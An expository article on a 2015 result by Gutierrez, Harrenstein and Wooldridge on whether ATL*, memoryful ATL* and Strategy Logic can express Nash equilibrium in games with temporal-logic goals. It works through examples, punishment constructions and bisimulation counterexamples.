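# Expressing Nash equilibrium in logics of strategy: the results of Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2015)

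## What must a logic say to describe a Nash equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player of a game, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This notion from game theory is also useful in computer science, where many systems consist of components that act at the same time and pursue different ends. One can model such a system as a game that goes on forever, with the components as players and the system's behaviour as the course of play. Each player's aim is then a property of that course, such as that a request eventually gets an answer or that a failure never occurs. Temporal logics are designed to express properties of this kind, and software can check them. To use the same software to check whether a system has a Nash equilibrium, one must first write "there is a Nash equilibrium" as a formula.

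In *Expressiveness and Complexity Results for Strategic Reasoning*, presented at the CONCUR conference in 2015, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge asked whether ATL* (alternating-time temporal logic) can express Nash equilibrium. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman had designed ATL* to describe what groups of players can bring about. It was probably the most popular logic of its kind in 2015, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used. Gutierrez and colleagues found that ATL* can express Nash equilibrium, with qualifications. This was unexpected, because *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) had given Nash equilibrium as an example of a property that can be written in Strategy Logic, a richer formalism, but not in ATL*.

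### Games, goals and equilibrium

The games are played on a concurrent game structure, a finite set of labelled states at each of which all players choose actions at once. The structure is a tuple M = (AP, Ag, Ac, St, s0, λ, δ), where Ag is the set of players 1, …, n, Ac is the set of actions, St is the set of states, and s0 is the initial state. AP is a set of atomic propositions, simple facts that are true or false at a state, and the function λ labels each state with the propositions true there. An action profile consists of one action for each player. The deterministic transition function δ takes a state and an action profile and returns the next state.

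Mogavero and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma as a small example. The police question two accomplices separately, and each can stay silent or defect by testifying against the other. Both are free at the start.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | both free, and the police will ask again |
| defects | silent | only player 1 free, for good |
| silent | defects | only player 2 free, for good |
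| defects | defects | both in jail, for good |

A run is an infinite sequence of states that the players' choices can produce. If both players stay silent forever, the run repeats the starting state forever. A strategy for a player is a function that assigns an action to every finite history of states, so the player's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. A strategy profile f = (f1, …, fn) gives every player a strategy and so determines the whole run, written ρ(f).

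Each player i has a goal γi, a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) that a run either satisfies or violates. LTL has the usual "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, and φUψ means that φ holds until ψ does. One can define Fφ, "eventually φ", and Gφ, "always φ", from these operators. In the example, let each accomplice want to be free at every moment, so that γ1 = G free1 and γ2 = G free2. A player prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent between runs, regardless of how soon it succeeds or what happens to the other players.

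Now write (f−i, gi) for the profile f with player i's strategy replaced by gi and all the other strategies left alone. The profile f is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy gi,

if ρ(f−i, gi) satisfies γi, then ρ(f) satisfies γi.

This means that if a player could satisfy its goal by deviating, the goal was already satisfied. *Rational Synthesis* (2009), an earlier study of players with LTL goals, uses the same implication. Players whose goals are satisfied always meet this condition, so we only need to check whether any other player could have satisfied its goal by changing its strategy while the rest kept theirs.

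In the accomplices example, a strategy can depend only on the number of rounds played while play stays in the starting state, so it amounts to a choice of when to defect first, if ever. If neither player ever defects, both goals hold and the profile is an equilibrium. If both defect in the first round, both go to jail, but this is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to silence would still face a defecting partner and go to jail. The profile is also an equilibrium if only player 1 defects in the first round, since player 2 goes to jail whether or not it defects too. The only profiles that are not equilibria are those in which the first defection comes later, for example in round five. At least one player then goes to jail who could have gone free by defecting in round one, when the other was still silent.

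### Why winning strategies seem the wrong tool

ATL* adds one kind of operator to LTL. For a coalition C, which can be any set of players, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the members of C have a joint strategy such that every run compatible with it satisfies ψ, whatever the players outside C do (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025, *ATL*AS*). If γi is player i's goal, ⟨⟨{i}⟩⟩γi means that player i has a winning strategy.

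This is enough for some games. Suppose two players have exactly opposite goals, so that on any run one wins and the other loses. A profile is an equilibrium only if the loser has no better reply, which means that the winner's strategy succeeds against everything the loser could try. So an equilibrium exists precisely when one of the players has a winning strategy, and ATL* can express that. Many questions in the design and verification of systems reduce to contests of this type between a system and a hostile environment.

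The accomplices' goals are not opposed, and the connection does not hold in their game. Either player can defect in the first round, and the other then goes to jail whether or not it stayed silent. Neither player therefore has a winning strategy, so ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩γ1 and ⟨⟨{2}⟩⟩γ2 are both false at the start. Yet the game has several equilibria, and in one of them both players achieve their goals. This is possible because a strategy in an equilibrium only has to be a best reply to what the other players are doing, while a winning strategy has to succeed whatever they do.

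Larger coalitions do not solve this problem. The formula ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩(γ1 ∧ ¬γ2) is true in the example because the players can together produce a run on which player 1 stays free and player 2 does not. But they can do so in more than one way. Player 1 might defect in round one, which gives an equilibrium, or in round five while player 2 stays silent, which does not. Either is enough to make the formula true, so it cannot distinguish them. It would also have to state that player 2 could not have done better against this same strategy of player 1, and ATL* has no direct way to express that. In *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts*, Guelev (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of vocabulary: strategies are only implicit in logics of this family, which have no symbols for them. This makes it hard to refer to the same strategy twice. A second ⟨⟨C⟩⟩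 placed inside the first quantifies over the strategies of all players afresh.

### Strategy Logic

In Strategy Logic (SL), formulas can refer to strategies by name. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman devised a first version for two players who take turns, and Mogavero and colleagues extended it to any number of players who move at once. The extended версion is LTL with variables for strategies. The quantifier ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", and a matching quantifier means "for every strategy x". To assign a strategy to a player, one writes (i,x), which means "let player i use x". ATL* also uses the brackets ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩, but with a coalition inside them instead of a variable.

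With two players, player 1 has a winning strategy if

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ¬⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (1,x)(2,z) ¬γ1,

that is, if there is a strategy x for which no strategy z of player 2 makes γ1 fail. Nash equilibrium is hardly longer:

⟨⟨x1⟩⟩ … ⟨⟨xn⟩⟩ (1,x1) … (n,xn) ⋀i ((⟨⟨y⟩⟩(i,y)γi) → γi)

In words, the formula is: "There are strategies x1 to xn such that, when player 1 uses x1, player 2 uses x2, and so on, the following is true of every player i. If player i would reach its goal by using some strategy y while the others keep theirs, then player i already reaches its goal." The large ∧ stands for "and", repeated over all players. The assignment (i,y) replaces player i's strategy and leaves the others unchanged, as f−i does in the definition of equilibrium. For example, the profile in which player 1 defects in round five and player 2 never defects fails the test. Player 2 would reach its goal with the strategy y of defecting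 at once, so the left side of the arrow is true, but the right side, γ2, is false.

The formula has no symbol for preference. It doesn't need one when each player has a single goal that it either reaches or misses, as in the games in the 2015 paper. Guelev points out that when players rank several objectives, someone has to reason outside the logic about which goals to put into the formula. He proposes an explicit preference operator to avoid this.

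### Why anyone still wanted ATL*

Strategy Logic can state the definition of equilibrium almost word for word, but the reason to look for a formula in a weaker logic is to reduce the computation needed. Two computational tasks matter for any such logic. Model checking is the task of deciding whether a given formula is true in a given structure, and satisfiability is the task of deciding whether any structure makes a given formula true.

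For ATL*, both tasks are in 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, meaning at most 2^(2^p(n)) steps for an input of size n, where p is some polynomial. Even with p(n) = n and an input of size 10, the bound is a number with 309 digits. A non-elementary problem is harder still, because the time needed to solve it grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of n twos grows this fast, since its height increases with n. Four twos make 65,536, and five make a number with nearly twenty thousand digits.

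Gutierrez and colleagues list four logics that researchers had developed to capture equilibria: SL; ATL with strategy contexts, in which players' earlier strategies stay in force when a new quantifier appears; quantified CTL*, which adds quantifiers over propositions to a logic of branching time; and Coordination Logic. They note that all four, in their general form, have non-elementary model checking and undecidable satisfiability. They add that very few practical tools supported anything stronger than ATL*. The lack of tools was perhaps a weaker argument than it sounds, since full ATL* had little tool support either. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli presented the first dedicated tool for it only in 2025; until then, users had to rely on software for a fragment of SL.

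A logic can be computationally hard to reason in even if a particular formula in it is not. SL is hard because it lets quantifiers over strategies alternate any number of times, but the equilibrium formula alternates them only once. An ATL* formula for equilibrium would still be useful, because everything known about ATL*, including how to decide satisfiability, would then apply to equilibria.

### Two problems, and two ways to capture them

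One can ask two questions about the existence of an equilibrium, and they match the two computational tasks of model checking and satisfiability. NE model checking is the problem of deciding, given a structure M and the players' goals, whether the resulting game has a Nash equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, treat it as the field's central decision problem because other questions reduce to it, such as whether some equilibrium run has a given LTL property. NE satisfiability is the problem of deciding, given only the players' goals and actions, whether there is a structure on which those players have a Nash equilibrium.

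NE satisfiability is trivial if the goals mention only labels that can be placed on states freely. A structure with a single state, to which every action profile leads back, is then always enough. Nobody's choice affects the run, so no deviation helps and every profile is an equilibrium. The problem is no longer trivial if the labels have to record what the players did, or if the structure must meet further requirements. For example, suppose both players always have the same two actions to choose from, and player 1 wants their opening actions to match while player 2 wants them to differ. Then no structure has an equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues hint at further requirements on the structure when they speak informally of a game in which a "desired" equilibrium exists.

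They also distinguish expressing a property from characterising a problem. A logic can *express* a property if some formula is true in exactly the structures that have the property. It can *characterise* a problem if every instance of the problem can be written in it, which is a weaker requirement. For example, propositional logic can characterise the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours are alike. For any map, one can write a propositional formula that is satisfiable if and only if such a colouring exists. But no propositional formula is true of exactly the three-colourable maps, because propositional formulas are not true or false of maps.

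For fixed players and goals, a formula that expresses the existence of a Nash equilibrium characterises two problems. Checking the formula on a given game shows whether that game has an equilibrium, and testing the formula for satisfiability shows whether any such game exists. The SL formula can be used for both. A weaker condition is enough to characterise only the second problem, NE satisfiability. If some structure has an equilibrium, the formula must be true in at least one such structure, but it may be false in many others. If no structure has an equilibrium, the formula must be unsatisfiable.

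This gap is why the 2015 answer is qualified. For games in which players take turns, Gutierrez and colleagues express the existence of an equilibrium outright, in a logic weaker than ATL*. For games with simultaneous moves, they characterise NE satisfiability in ATL*, but NE model checking only for a special class of games. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues later wrote in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) that ATL* captures equilibria only "up to bisimilarity", that is, without distinguishing structures whose states match move for move.

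## How can winning strategies and memory describe an equilibrium?

Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge adapt an old idea about repeated games to games with LTL goals. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can keep to an arrangement that some of them dislike, as long as everyone expects the others to punish whoever breaks it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. In the LTL version, the players settle on a run, and if one of them leaves it, the rest drop their own goals and work only against that player's goal.

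Only players who lose on a run have a reason to deviate from it, so the run is stable if each of them would still lose after deviating. ATL* can express whether the other players can make player j lose, that is, whether they have a winning strategy for the goal ¬γj.

### Deviation, attribution and punishment

A deviation from a run ρ is a finite history that follows ρ up to some point and then takes one step off it. For example, suppose that on ρ the two accomplices stay silent for four rounds, then player 1 alone defects in the fifth and player 2 loses. If player 2 instead defects in round one, play moves from the starting state to the state in which only player 2 is free. The history consisting of these two states is a deviation from ρ.

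The others need to know whom to punish. A deviation π is attributable to player j if some strategy profile produces ρ and player j, by changing only its own strategy in that profile, could have produced a run that begins with π. It is uniquely attributable to j if no other single player could have caused it. (The original definition asks that {j} be the only set of players who could have caused π. Taken literally, no deviation by one player would ever qualify, since any larger group that contains j could have caused it too, with the extra members changing nothing. The proofs only need the weaker reading.)

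Player j is punishable at ρ if the other players have strategies that prevent γj from being satisfied after every deviation attributable only to j, whatever j does afterwards. In the example, player 2 is not punishable, because once it has defected alone it stays free forever.

Lemma 3 of the 2015 paper shows that the deviations can be checked separately. Player j is punishable at ρ if and only if, for every deviation π uniquely attributable to j, the other players have strategies that ensure that every run beginning with π violates γj. The definition requires one set of punishment strategies that works after all deviations, while the lemma allows a different set for each. The two conditions are equivalent because a deviation ends with its first step off ρ, so no deviation is the beginning of another. Since a strategy can depend on the whole history, the separate sets can be combined into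 one that uses, after each π, the strategies that work against π.

Lemma 4 applies when every deviation from ρ that a single player could have caused is uniquely attributable. In that case, ρ is the run of some Nash equilibrium if and only if every player whose goal fails on ρ is punishable at ρ.

To see that punishability is enough, let all players follow ρ until someone leaves it. If only the loser j could have caused the deviation, the others switch to their punishment strategies against j. If j alone changes its strategy, then either the run is still ρ, on which j loses, or it leaves ρ and the others prevent γj from being achieved. The others must be able to tell who deviated when they switch, because if either of two losers could have caused the deviation, they would have to punish both at once. This may be impossible, for instance if the only way to deny one of them its goal is to let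 the other achieve its own.

Conversely, suppose an equilibrium produces ρ but some loser j is not punishable. By Lemma 3, there is a deviation π after which no strategies of the other players, including their equilibrium strategies, can keep j from its goal in every case. So j could gain by steering play to π and continuing with a strategy that satisfies γj, which contradicts equilibrium.

This half of the argument has a small gap. It relies on j being able to reach π against the actions that the others take in this particular equilibrium, but attribution only requires that j could reach π against some profile that produces ρ. Suppose player 1 chooses to stop or continue and, in the same step, player 2 chooses p or q. If player 1 stops, play goes to the same quiet state whatever player 2 chose. If player 1 continues, play goes to a state labelled with player 2's choice and stays there. Player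 1's goal is F p and player 2's is F q. Stopping and choosing q form an equilibrium. But the same run would result if player 2 had chosen p, and then player 1 could have moved to the state labelled p, where it has won and nobody can punish it. So by the definition player 1 is not punishable, even though the run is an equilibrium run. The gap does not affect Lemma 4 if the run determines which actions the players took, as it does in the structures that Gutierrez and colleagues use later.

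### Why the punishers need a memory

Goals apply to the whole run from the start of play, so the punishers must take account of what has already happened. Let player j's goal γj be F p ∧ F q. Suppose p holds once, early on ρ, and q never does, so j loses. Suppose also that j can later leave ρ for a state where q holds and p does not, and that play then stays there forever. Then j achieves its goal by leaving, since p has already occurred. In ATL*, however, a formula under ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ concerns only the future from the current state. Since p never occurs again, the formula ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩¬γj, where Ag−j stands for all players except j, would be true at the state with q, even though j has achieved its goal.

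A logic without this defect already existed. Mogavero, Murano and Vardi had introduced mATL*, or memoryful ATL*, in *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. They had multi-agent planning in mind and wanted to describe agents that "relent", meaning that they change their goals and strategies in light of what has happened so far. The logic has the same formulas as ATL* plus one new proposition, "present".

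To evaluate a formula of mATL* one needs a run ρ, a position t on it, and a finite history π that serves as a bookmark. Write ρ[0…t] for the part of ρ up to and including position t, and ρ[0…t) for the same part without its last state. The two new rules are:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ holds at (ρ, t, π) if the coalition C has a joint strategy such that, for every compatible run ρ′ from the state ρ[t], φ holds at (ρ[0…t)ρ′, 0, ρ[0…t]).
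- present holds at (ρ, t, π) if ρ[0…t] = π.

The coalition therefore chooses a strategy only for the future, but every resulting run includes the past. The 0 means that φ is evaluated from the beginning of the run, and the bookmark moves to the moment when the coalition made its choice. The proposition "present" is true only at the bookmark, so we can still evaluate a property from the current moment, as ATL* does, by writing ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F(present ∧ φ).

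mATL* is exactly as expressive as ATL*, so every formula of mATL* has an equivalent without "present" and without memory. The known translation causes a non-elementary increase in formula length, and Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that this is why an ATL* formula for equilibrium had been so hard to find. The increase known to be unavoidable is much smaller. Mogavero (2010), in *Logics in Computer Science*, showed that mATL* can be exponentially more succinct than ATL*.

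An example from a related logic suggests where the length comes from. This logic has operators for the past and evaluates formulas at the current moment of a remembered run. In *Results on Alternating-Time Temporal Logics with Linear Past*, Bozzelli, Murano and Sorrentino (2018) consider the property that whenever a state agrees with the first state on p1, …, pn, it also agrees with it on p0. The length of the formula grows in proportion to n with the past operators but at least exponentially without them, because the logic then has no direct way to refer back to the first state.

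Without "present", mATL* is strictly weaker than ATL*. Every ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ then returns to the start of play, and no operator can bring the evaluation back to the current moment. This weaker logic is still sufficient for games in which players take turns.

### When one player moves at a time

In a sequential game only one player has a real choice at each state, so any step off the run is the doing of the player whose turn it was. Gutierrez and colleagues express the existence of an equilibrium in such games by

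E ⋀j (¬γj → G ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩ ¬γj).

Here E is short for ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ and means "there is a run such that". The formula requires a run on which, for every player j who loses, the other players could at every point still ensure that j loses. Whether j achieves its goal is judged from the start of play.

Suppose player 1 either stops, which ends the game, or continues, in which case player 2 picks p or q. The goals are again F p and F q. If player 1 stops, both players lose, so the formula requires that each player can prevent the other's goal. Player 2 can prevent p by picking q if player 1 continues, and player 1 can prevent q by stopping. The run on which player 1 stops is therefore an equilibrium run, and player 2's threat to pick q keeps player 1 from continuing.

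If q is removed, p is player 2's only option. Nobody can then prevent p once player 1 continues, so ⟨⟨{2}⟩⟩¬F p is false at the start and stopping is no longer stable. Continuing is stable, since player 1 wins and player 2 has no alternative. Player 2 need not want to carry out the threat to choose q. If q is available but both players want p, stopping is still an equilibrium run, because player 2 never gets a turn and so gains nothing by dropping the threat.

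The formula tests for punishment at the states of the run, before any player has deviated from it. This makes no difference in a sequential game, because at a state where player j moves, the others have nothing to decide and can react after seeing what j does.

### When players move at once

The same condition is necessary in games with simultaneous moves, but it is no longer sufficient. In any equilibrium, the other players' strategies defeat each loser j from every point of the run onwards, since otherwise j would deviate. However, ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩ lets the other players choose their current actions to punish j. In an equilibrium, they play the actions that the run requires until they see j deviate, so they can only start punishing j in the step after the deviation.

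A game with a single round is enough to show the difference. The players move at the same time, and the result stands forever. Each player shows one side of a coin, except that player 2 may pass instead. Player 1 wants the sides to match and player 2 wants them to differ, but both lose if player 2 passes.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | player 1 wins | player 2 wins | nobody wins |
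| Player 1: tails | player 2 wins | player 1 wins | nobody wins |

This game has no equilibrium. If both players show a coin, the loser would have won by showing the other side. If player 2 passes, it would have won by showing the side that player 1 did not. Yet the sequential formula is true because of the run on which player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails. Player 1 loses on this run, and at the start player 2 could defeat player 1 by passing, whatever player 1 did. But player 2 shows tails on this run instead of passing, so player 1 would win by switching to tails and matching the coins.

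A correct formula must therefore keep the others' actions fixed for one step, let only j's action vary, and ask about punishment from the resulting state. ATL* and mATL* have no names for actions, so the states have to carry this information as labels. Write did(i,x) for "player i has just played x" and can(i,x) for "player i can play x here". For an action profile d, let di be player i's action in it. The whole formula is

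φNE = (E ⋁W⊆Ag (NEGoal(W) ∧ AllPunishable(Ag∖W))) ∧ NormForm.

It requires a run and a set W of winners. NEGoal(W) states that the goals of the players in W hold on the run and the goals of all others fail. AllPunishable(L), where L is the set of losers, is

G ⋀d (InRun(d) → ⋀j∈L A F(present ∧ X(AttDev(j,d) → ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩¬γj))).

At each point of the run, InRun(d) identifies the action profile d that the players are about to choose, using the labels of the next state. A, short for ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, means "on every run", and here it covers everything that could happen from this point on. Since A returns the evaluation to the start of play, F(present ∧ …) brings it forward to the current moment, and X then moves it one step further. There AttDev(j,d) is true if the labels show that every player except j followed d and j did not. If so, the others must be able to defeat γj. This last ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩ also returns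 the evaluation to the start of play, but no "present" moves it forward again, because γj has to be judged from the beginning.

In the coin game, let d be heads for player 1 and tails for player 2. AttDev(1,d) is true in the state where both have just shown tails. Player 1 has won in that state, so ⟨⟨{2}⟩⟩¬γ1 is false there, and the equilibrium formula correctly rejects the run.

### Making states show what was played

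The remaining part, NormForm, constrains the action labels. Every state must carry exactly one label did(i,x) for each player i, and must carry can(i,x) if and only if some next state carries did(i,x).

An ordinary structure cannot always have such labels. A sequence of action profiles determines a single run, but several sequences can lead to the same run, as Gutierrez and colleagues stress in their 2018 paper. In the coin game, two heads and two tails both lead to the state in which the coins match, so no single set of labels on that state could be right in both cases. The labels require a deterministic past, in which only one action profile can lead into any given state: if δ(s′, d′) = s and δ(s″, d″) = s, then d′ = d″. This property also closes the gap in the proof of Lemma 4, because the run then determines every action profile, and two profiles that differ only in j's action identify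 j alone.

Gutierrez and colleagues convert any structure to this form in two steps. The first makes a copy (s,d) of each state s for every action profile d. This copy represents being in s just after the players played d, and it keeps the labels of s. If d′ leads from s to s′ in the original structure, it leads from (s,d) to (s′,d′) in the new one. The second step adds the labels did and can, which produces a Moore structure, named after a type of machine whose output depends only on its current state.

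Most of the growth comes from copying the states, since the labels add little. The new structure has size O(|D| × |M|), where D is the set of action profiles and M is the original structure. The coin game has four states and six action profiles, so copying produces 24 states, and play can reach 19 of them. |D| grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 action profiles.

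A formula of mATL* that uses only the original labels has the same truth value in the new structure as in the old one. So any such formula that has a model has one that is a Moore structure with deterministic past. The new structure may not preserve equilibria, however, because a strategy can depend on which copy of a state the play has reached.

Theorem 9 states that φNE is satisfiable if and only if there is a Moore structure with deterministic past on which players with the given goals and actions have a Nash equilibrium. However, NormForm constrains only the pattern of the labels, not whether they are true. If every state of the coin game is labelled as if both players had just shown heads and could do nothing else, NormForm holds and AttDev is never true, so φNE is true although the game has no equilibrium. This does not affect the theorem in the cases where NE satisfiability is trivial.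 In the other cases, "satisfiable" must mean satisfiable in a structure whose labels record the actions correctly, as the definition of a Moore structure requires.

φNE is a formula of mATL*, and its translation into ATL* gives Gutierrez and colleagues their characterisation of NE satisfiability for games with simultaneous moves.

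## Can ATL* tell which games have a Nash equilibrium?

ATL* can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium in sequential games, and in games with a deterministic past once their states carry action labels. It cannot do so for all games with simultaneous moves, at least if strategies depend on the past states, as they have so far. This is because an ATL* formula has the same truth value in any two bisimilar structures, and some games with an equilibrium are bisimilar to games without one.

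### Bisimilar structures

Two structures with the same players, actions and propositions are bisimilar if one can pair up their states so that the two initial states form a pair and every pair (s, t) meets two conditions:

- s and t carry the same labels.
- The players can choose the same action profiles at s and at t, and each profile leads from s and t to two states that again form a pair.

A state may belong to several pairs, so bisimilar structures can differ in size. For example, the copying step that gives a structure a deterministic past always produces a bisimilar structure, because every copy (s,d) forms a pair with s. Bisimilar structures allow the same sequences of action profiles, and each sequence produces the same labels in both structures, so it satisfies the same LTL goals in both.

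To see why ATL* cannot separate such structures, suppose that a coalition C has a joint strategy in M that ensures ψ, and that its members must play in a bisimilar structure M′. They imagine a parallel play in M and, at each step, choose the actions that their strategy prescribes there. They then see the next state of M′, but perhaps not what the other players did. So they pick, by a fixed rule, actions of the others that would have led to this state, and they advance the imagined play using these actions and their own. The imagined state and the real one are therefore always bisimilar. Since the strategy ensures ψ against all opponents, ψ holds on the imagined run even if the coalition guesses the others' actions wrongly, and so it also holds on the real run.

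In an equilibrium, a wrong guess can do harm, because the players have to know whom to punish.

### A three-player counterexample

In 2017 Gutierrez and colleagues, joined by Giuseppe Perelli, published two bisimilar games, only one of which has a Nash equilibrium. At every step, players 1 and 2 each choose a or b, and player 3 chooses a, b, a′ or b′. The goals are γ1 = F p, γ2 = F q and γ3 = G ¬(p ∨ q), so player 3 wants to keep both of the others from achieving their goals.

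In the smaller structure, which I will call the merged game, play starts at s0. If players 1 and 2 choose the same letter, play moves to s4, where no atomic proposition is true and nothing further happens. Otherwise, play moves to s1, and the next choices determine the outcome.

| Player 3's choice at s1 | Result |
|---|---|
| a | p holds if player 1 chooses b; otherwise play moves to s4 |
| b | p holds if player 1 chooses a; otherwise play moves to s4 |
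| a′ | q holds if player 2 chooses b; otherwise play moves to s4 |
| b′ | q holds if player 2 chooses a; otherwise play moves to s4 |

If player 3 plays a or b, player 1 can win but player 2 cannot, and if player 3 plays a′ or b′, only player 2 can win.

The merged game has no equilibrium. If a run reaches p or q, player 3 loses, although it could have won by choosing the same letter as player 1 at s1. If a run ends in s4, players 1 and 2 both lose. Player 3's strategy fixes one choice at s1, even if play never gets there. If this choice is a or b, player 1 can ensure that the first letters differ and then choose the letter that player 3 did not. If it is a′ or b′, player 2 can win in the same way.

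The split game has a second copy of s1, called s1′. The same choices lead to the same results from both copies. When the first letters of players 1 and 2 differ, the three opening choices determine which copy play reaches:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3: a or a′ | Player 3: b or b′ |
|---|---|---|
| b, a | s1 | s1′ |
| a, b | s1′ | s1 |

This game has an equilibrium in which all three players open with a, play moves to s4, and player 3 wins. If player 1 opens with b instead, play moves to s1, where player 3 chooses a′ and so rules out p. If player 2 opens with b instead, play moves to s1′, where player 3 chooses b and so rules out q. Players 1 and 2 therefore gain nothing by deviating. Player 3 may lose its own goal when it punishes, since player 2 can still reach q after player 1 deviates, but this does not matter because no player has a reason to deviate in the first place.

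Player 3 can tell who deviated only because it also knows what the others were supposed to play. If players 1 and 2 had both planned to open with b, reaching the same state s1 would have meant that player 2 had deviated.

The two structures are bisimilar. The bisimulation pairs both s1 and s1′ with the single s1 of the merged game, and every other state with the state of the same name. Every ATL* formula is therefore true in both structures or false in both, so no ATL* formula is true in exactly the structures where players with these three goals have an equilibrium. Adding propositions would not help, because one can copy any labels on the merged game to the split game by giving s1′ the same labels as s1.

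The example also matters for verification tools, which Gutierrez and colleagues point out routinely merge identical parts of a structure before analysing it. A tool that did this to the split game would report no equilibrium.

### What "up to bisimilarity" means

Merging states can leave a game with no equilibrium. Splitting states can create an equilibrium, as the example shows, and a game that had one before the split still has one afterward.

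The strategies used so far are run-based, meaning that they assign actions to histories of states. The proof also uses computation-based strategies, which assign actions to histories of action profiles, so a player can react to everything that the others did. Theorem 3.5 of the 2018 paper implies that every run-based equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may deviate to computation-based strategies. If player j can gain with such a deviation while the others keep their strategies, the deviation produces a single run. Player j can produce the same run with a run-based strategy that plays the required action at each successive state, so j could already gain with a run-based deviation. Gutierrez and colleagues compare this with randomised strategies in ordinary game theory, where an equilibrium without randomisation remains an equilibrium when players may randomise.

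Suppose a game has a run-based equilibrium, and its states are split to give it a deterministic past. The original equilibrium is also computation-based, and computation-based equilibria carry over to any bisimilar structure because the same sequences of action profiles are possible there and satisfy the same goals. In the new structure, each state determines which action profile led to it, so strategies that depend on states can do everything that computation-based strategies can. The new game therefore also has a run-based equilibrium.

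This gives "up to bisimilarity" an exact meaning. After one splits and labels a structure M, φNE, the equilibrium formula for simultaneous moves, is true if and only if some structure bisimilar to M has a run-based equilibrium. M itself may not have one, and the merged game is an example. It has five states and 16 action profiles, so copying produces 80 states, of which play can reach 57. In this larger structure player 3 can see exactly who deviated, and φNE is true, although the merged game has no equilibrium. But if φNE is false after the transformation, the original game has no equilibrium.

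None of this is a problem for NE satisfiability. If any structure has an equilibrium for the given goals, its split version has one too, so it is enough to search structures with a deterministic past. For NE model checking, Gutierrez and colleagues noted in 2015 that the given game must have a deterministic past from the outset, so that the copying step is unnecessary. Adding action labels is harmless because it doesn't change the states, and hence doesn't change the strategies.

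### What the players can observe

The equilibrium formula of Strategy Logic (SL) is true in the split game and false in the merged one, so SL is not invariant under bisimilarity when strategies are run-based. Mogavero had already shown in 2013 that ordinary bisimulations do not preserve the truth of SL formulas, according to *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies* (Belardinelli, Dima and Murano, 2018). Local isomorphism, a much stricter relation, does preserve their truth.

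SL becomes invariant under bisimulation if strategies are computation-based or if they are trace-based. A trace-based strategy depends only on the labels of the past states. Bisimilar structures have the same histories of action profiles and the same histories of labels, so a strategy of either kind for one structure is also a strategy for the other. The quantifier "there is a strategy x" therefore ranges over the same strategies in both. A run-based strategy for one structure may not be a strategy for the other, because the two structures can have different states.

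The change affects everything SL can express. Strong equilibria and subgame-perfect equilibria both become invariant. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can profitably deviate together. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains an equilibrium after every possible history.

Gutierrez and colleagues also propose restricting run-based strategies to those that are bisimulation-invariant, meaning that they prescribe the same action after any two histories whose states are bisimilar step by step. Under this restriction, player 3 could no longer treat s1 and s1′ differently. Equilibria in such strategies also carry over between bisimilar structures.

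| A strategy depends on | Bisimilarity preserves existence of equilibrium? | Split game | Merged game |
|---|---|---|---|
| past action profiles (computation-based) | yes | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| past states (run-based) | no | equilibrium | none |
| past states, treating bisimilar histories alike | yes | none | none |
| past labels (trace-based) | yes | none | none |

Under each of the three invariant models, if one of two bisimilar games has a Nash equilibrium, so does the other. But whether the merged and split games have one depends on the model. With computation-based strategies, player 3 can punish whichever player deviated, even in the merged game, because the profiles (b,a,a) and (a,b,a) are different. With trace-based strategies, player 3 cannot do this even in the split game, because s1 and s1′ carry the same labels.

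### Where the problem disappears

The counterexample depends on a third player who cannot tell which of two others deviated. In a two-player game, a player who sees a deviation it did not make knows that the other player made it. A profile is then an equilibrium if and only if, for each player who loses, the other player's strategy defeats that player's goal against every possible reply. Such strategies can be carried over to a bisimilar structure by much the same method of imagined play as before. Gutierrez and colleagues use this to prove that bisimilarity preserves the existence of run-based equilibria in two-player games with LTL goals. Once any such game has been split and labelled, φNE is therefore true if and only if the game has a run-based equilibrium.

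The restriction to LTL goals matters because the problem can return when goals depend on the actions themselves. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 can leave the agreed run by action b or action c, and both lead to the same state. Player 2 has one way to stop player 1 after b and another after c, but cannot see which action player 1 chose. This is the same difficulty as not knowing which of two players deviated.

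The problem does not arise in iterated Boolean games, whatever the number of players. In every round, each player sets its own propositions to true or false, and the next state is labelled with exactly these values. The labels therefore show what every player just did. Two different histories can then never be bisimilar, and all the models of strategy coincide. These games have a deterministic past and already include the information required for φNE, so ATL* can be used to distinguish those that have an equilibrium from those that don't.

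Sequential games avoid the problem too, since a deviation is always the doing of the player whose turn it was.

### The 2015 summary

In 2015 Gutierrez and colleagues summarised which logics can be used for which problem. Their table has separate entries for two players and for more, but the entries are the same:

| | Sequential games | Games with simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|
| NE satisfiability | mATL* without "present" | ATL* |
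| NE model checking | mATL* without "present" | SL |

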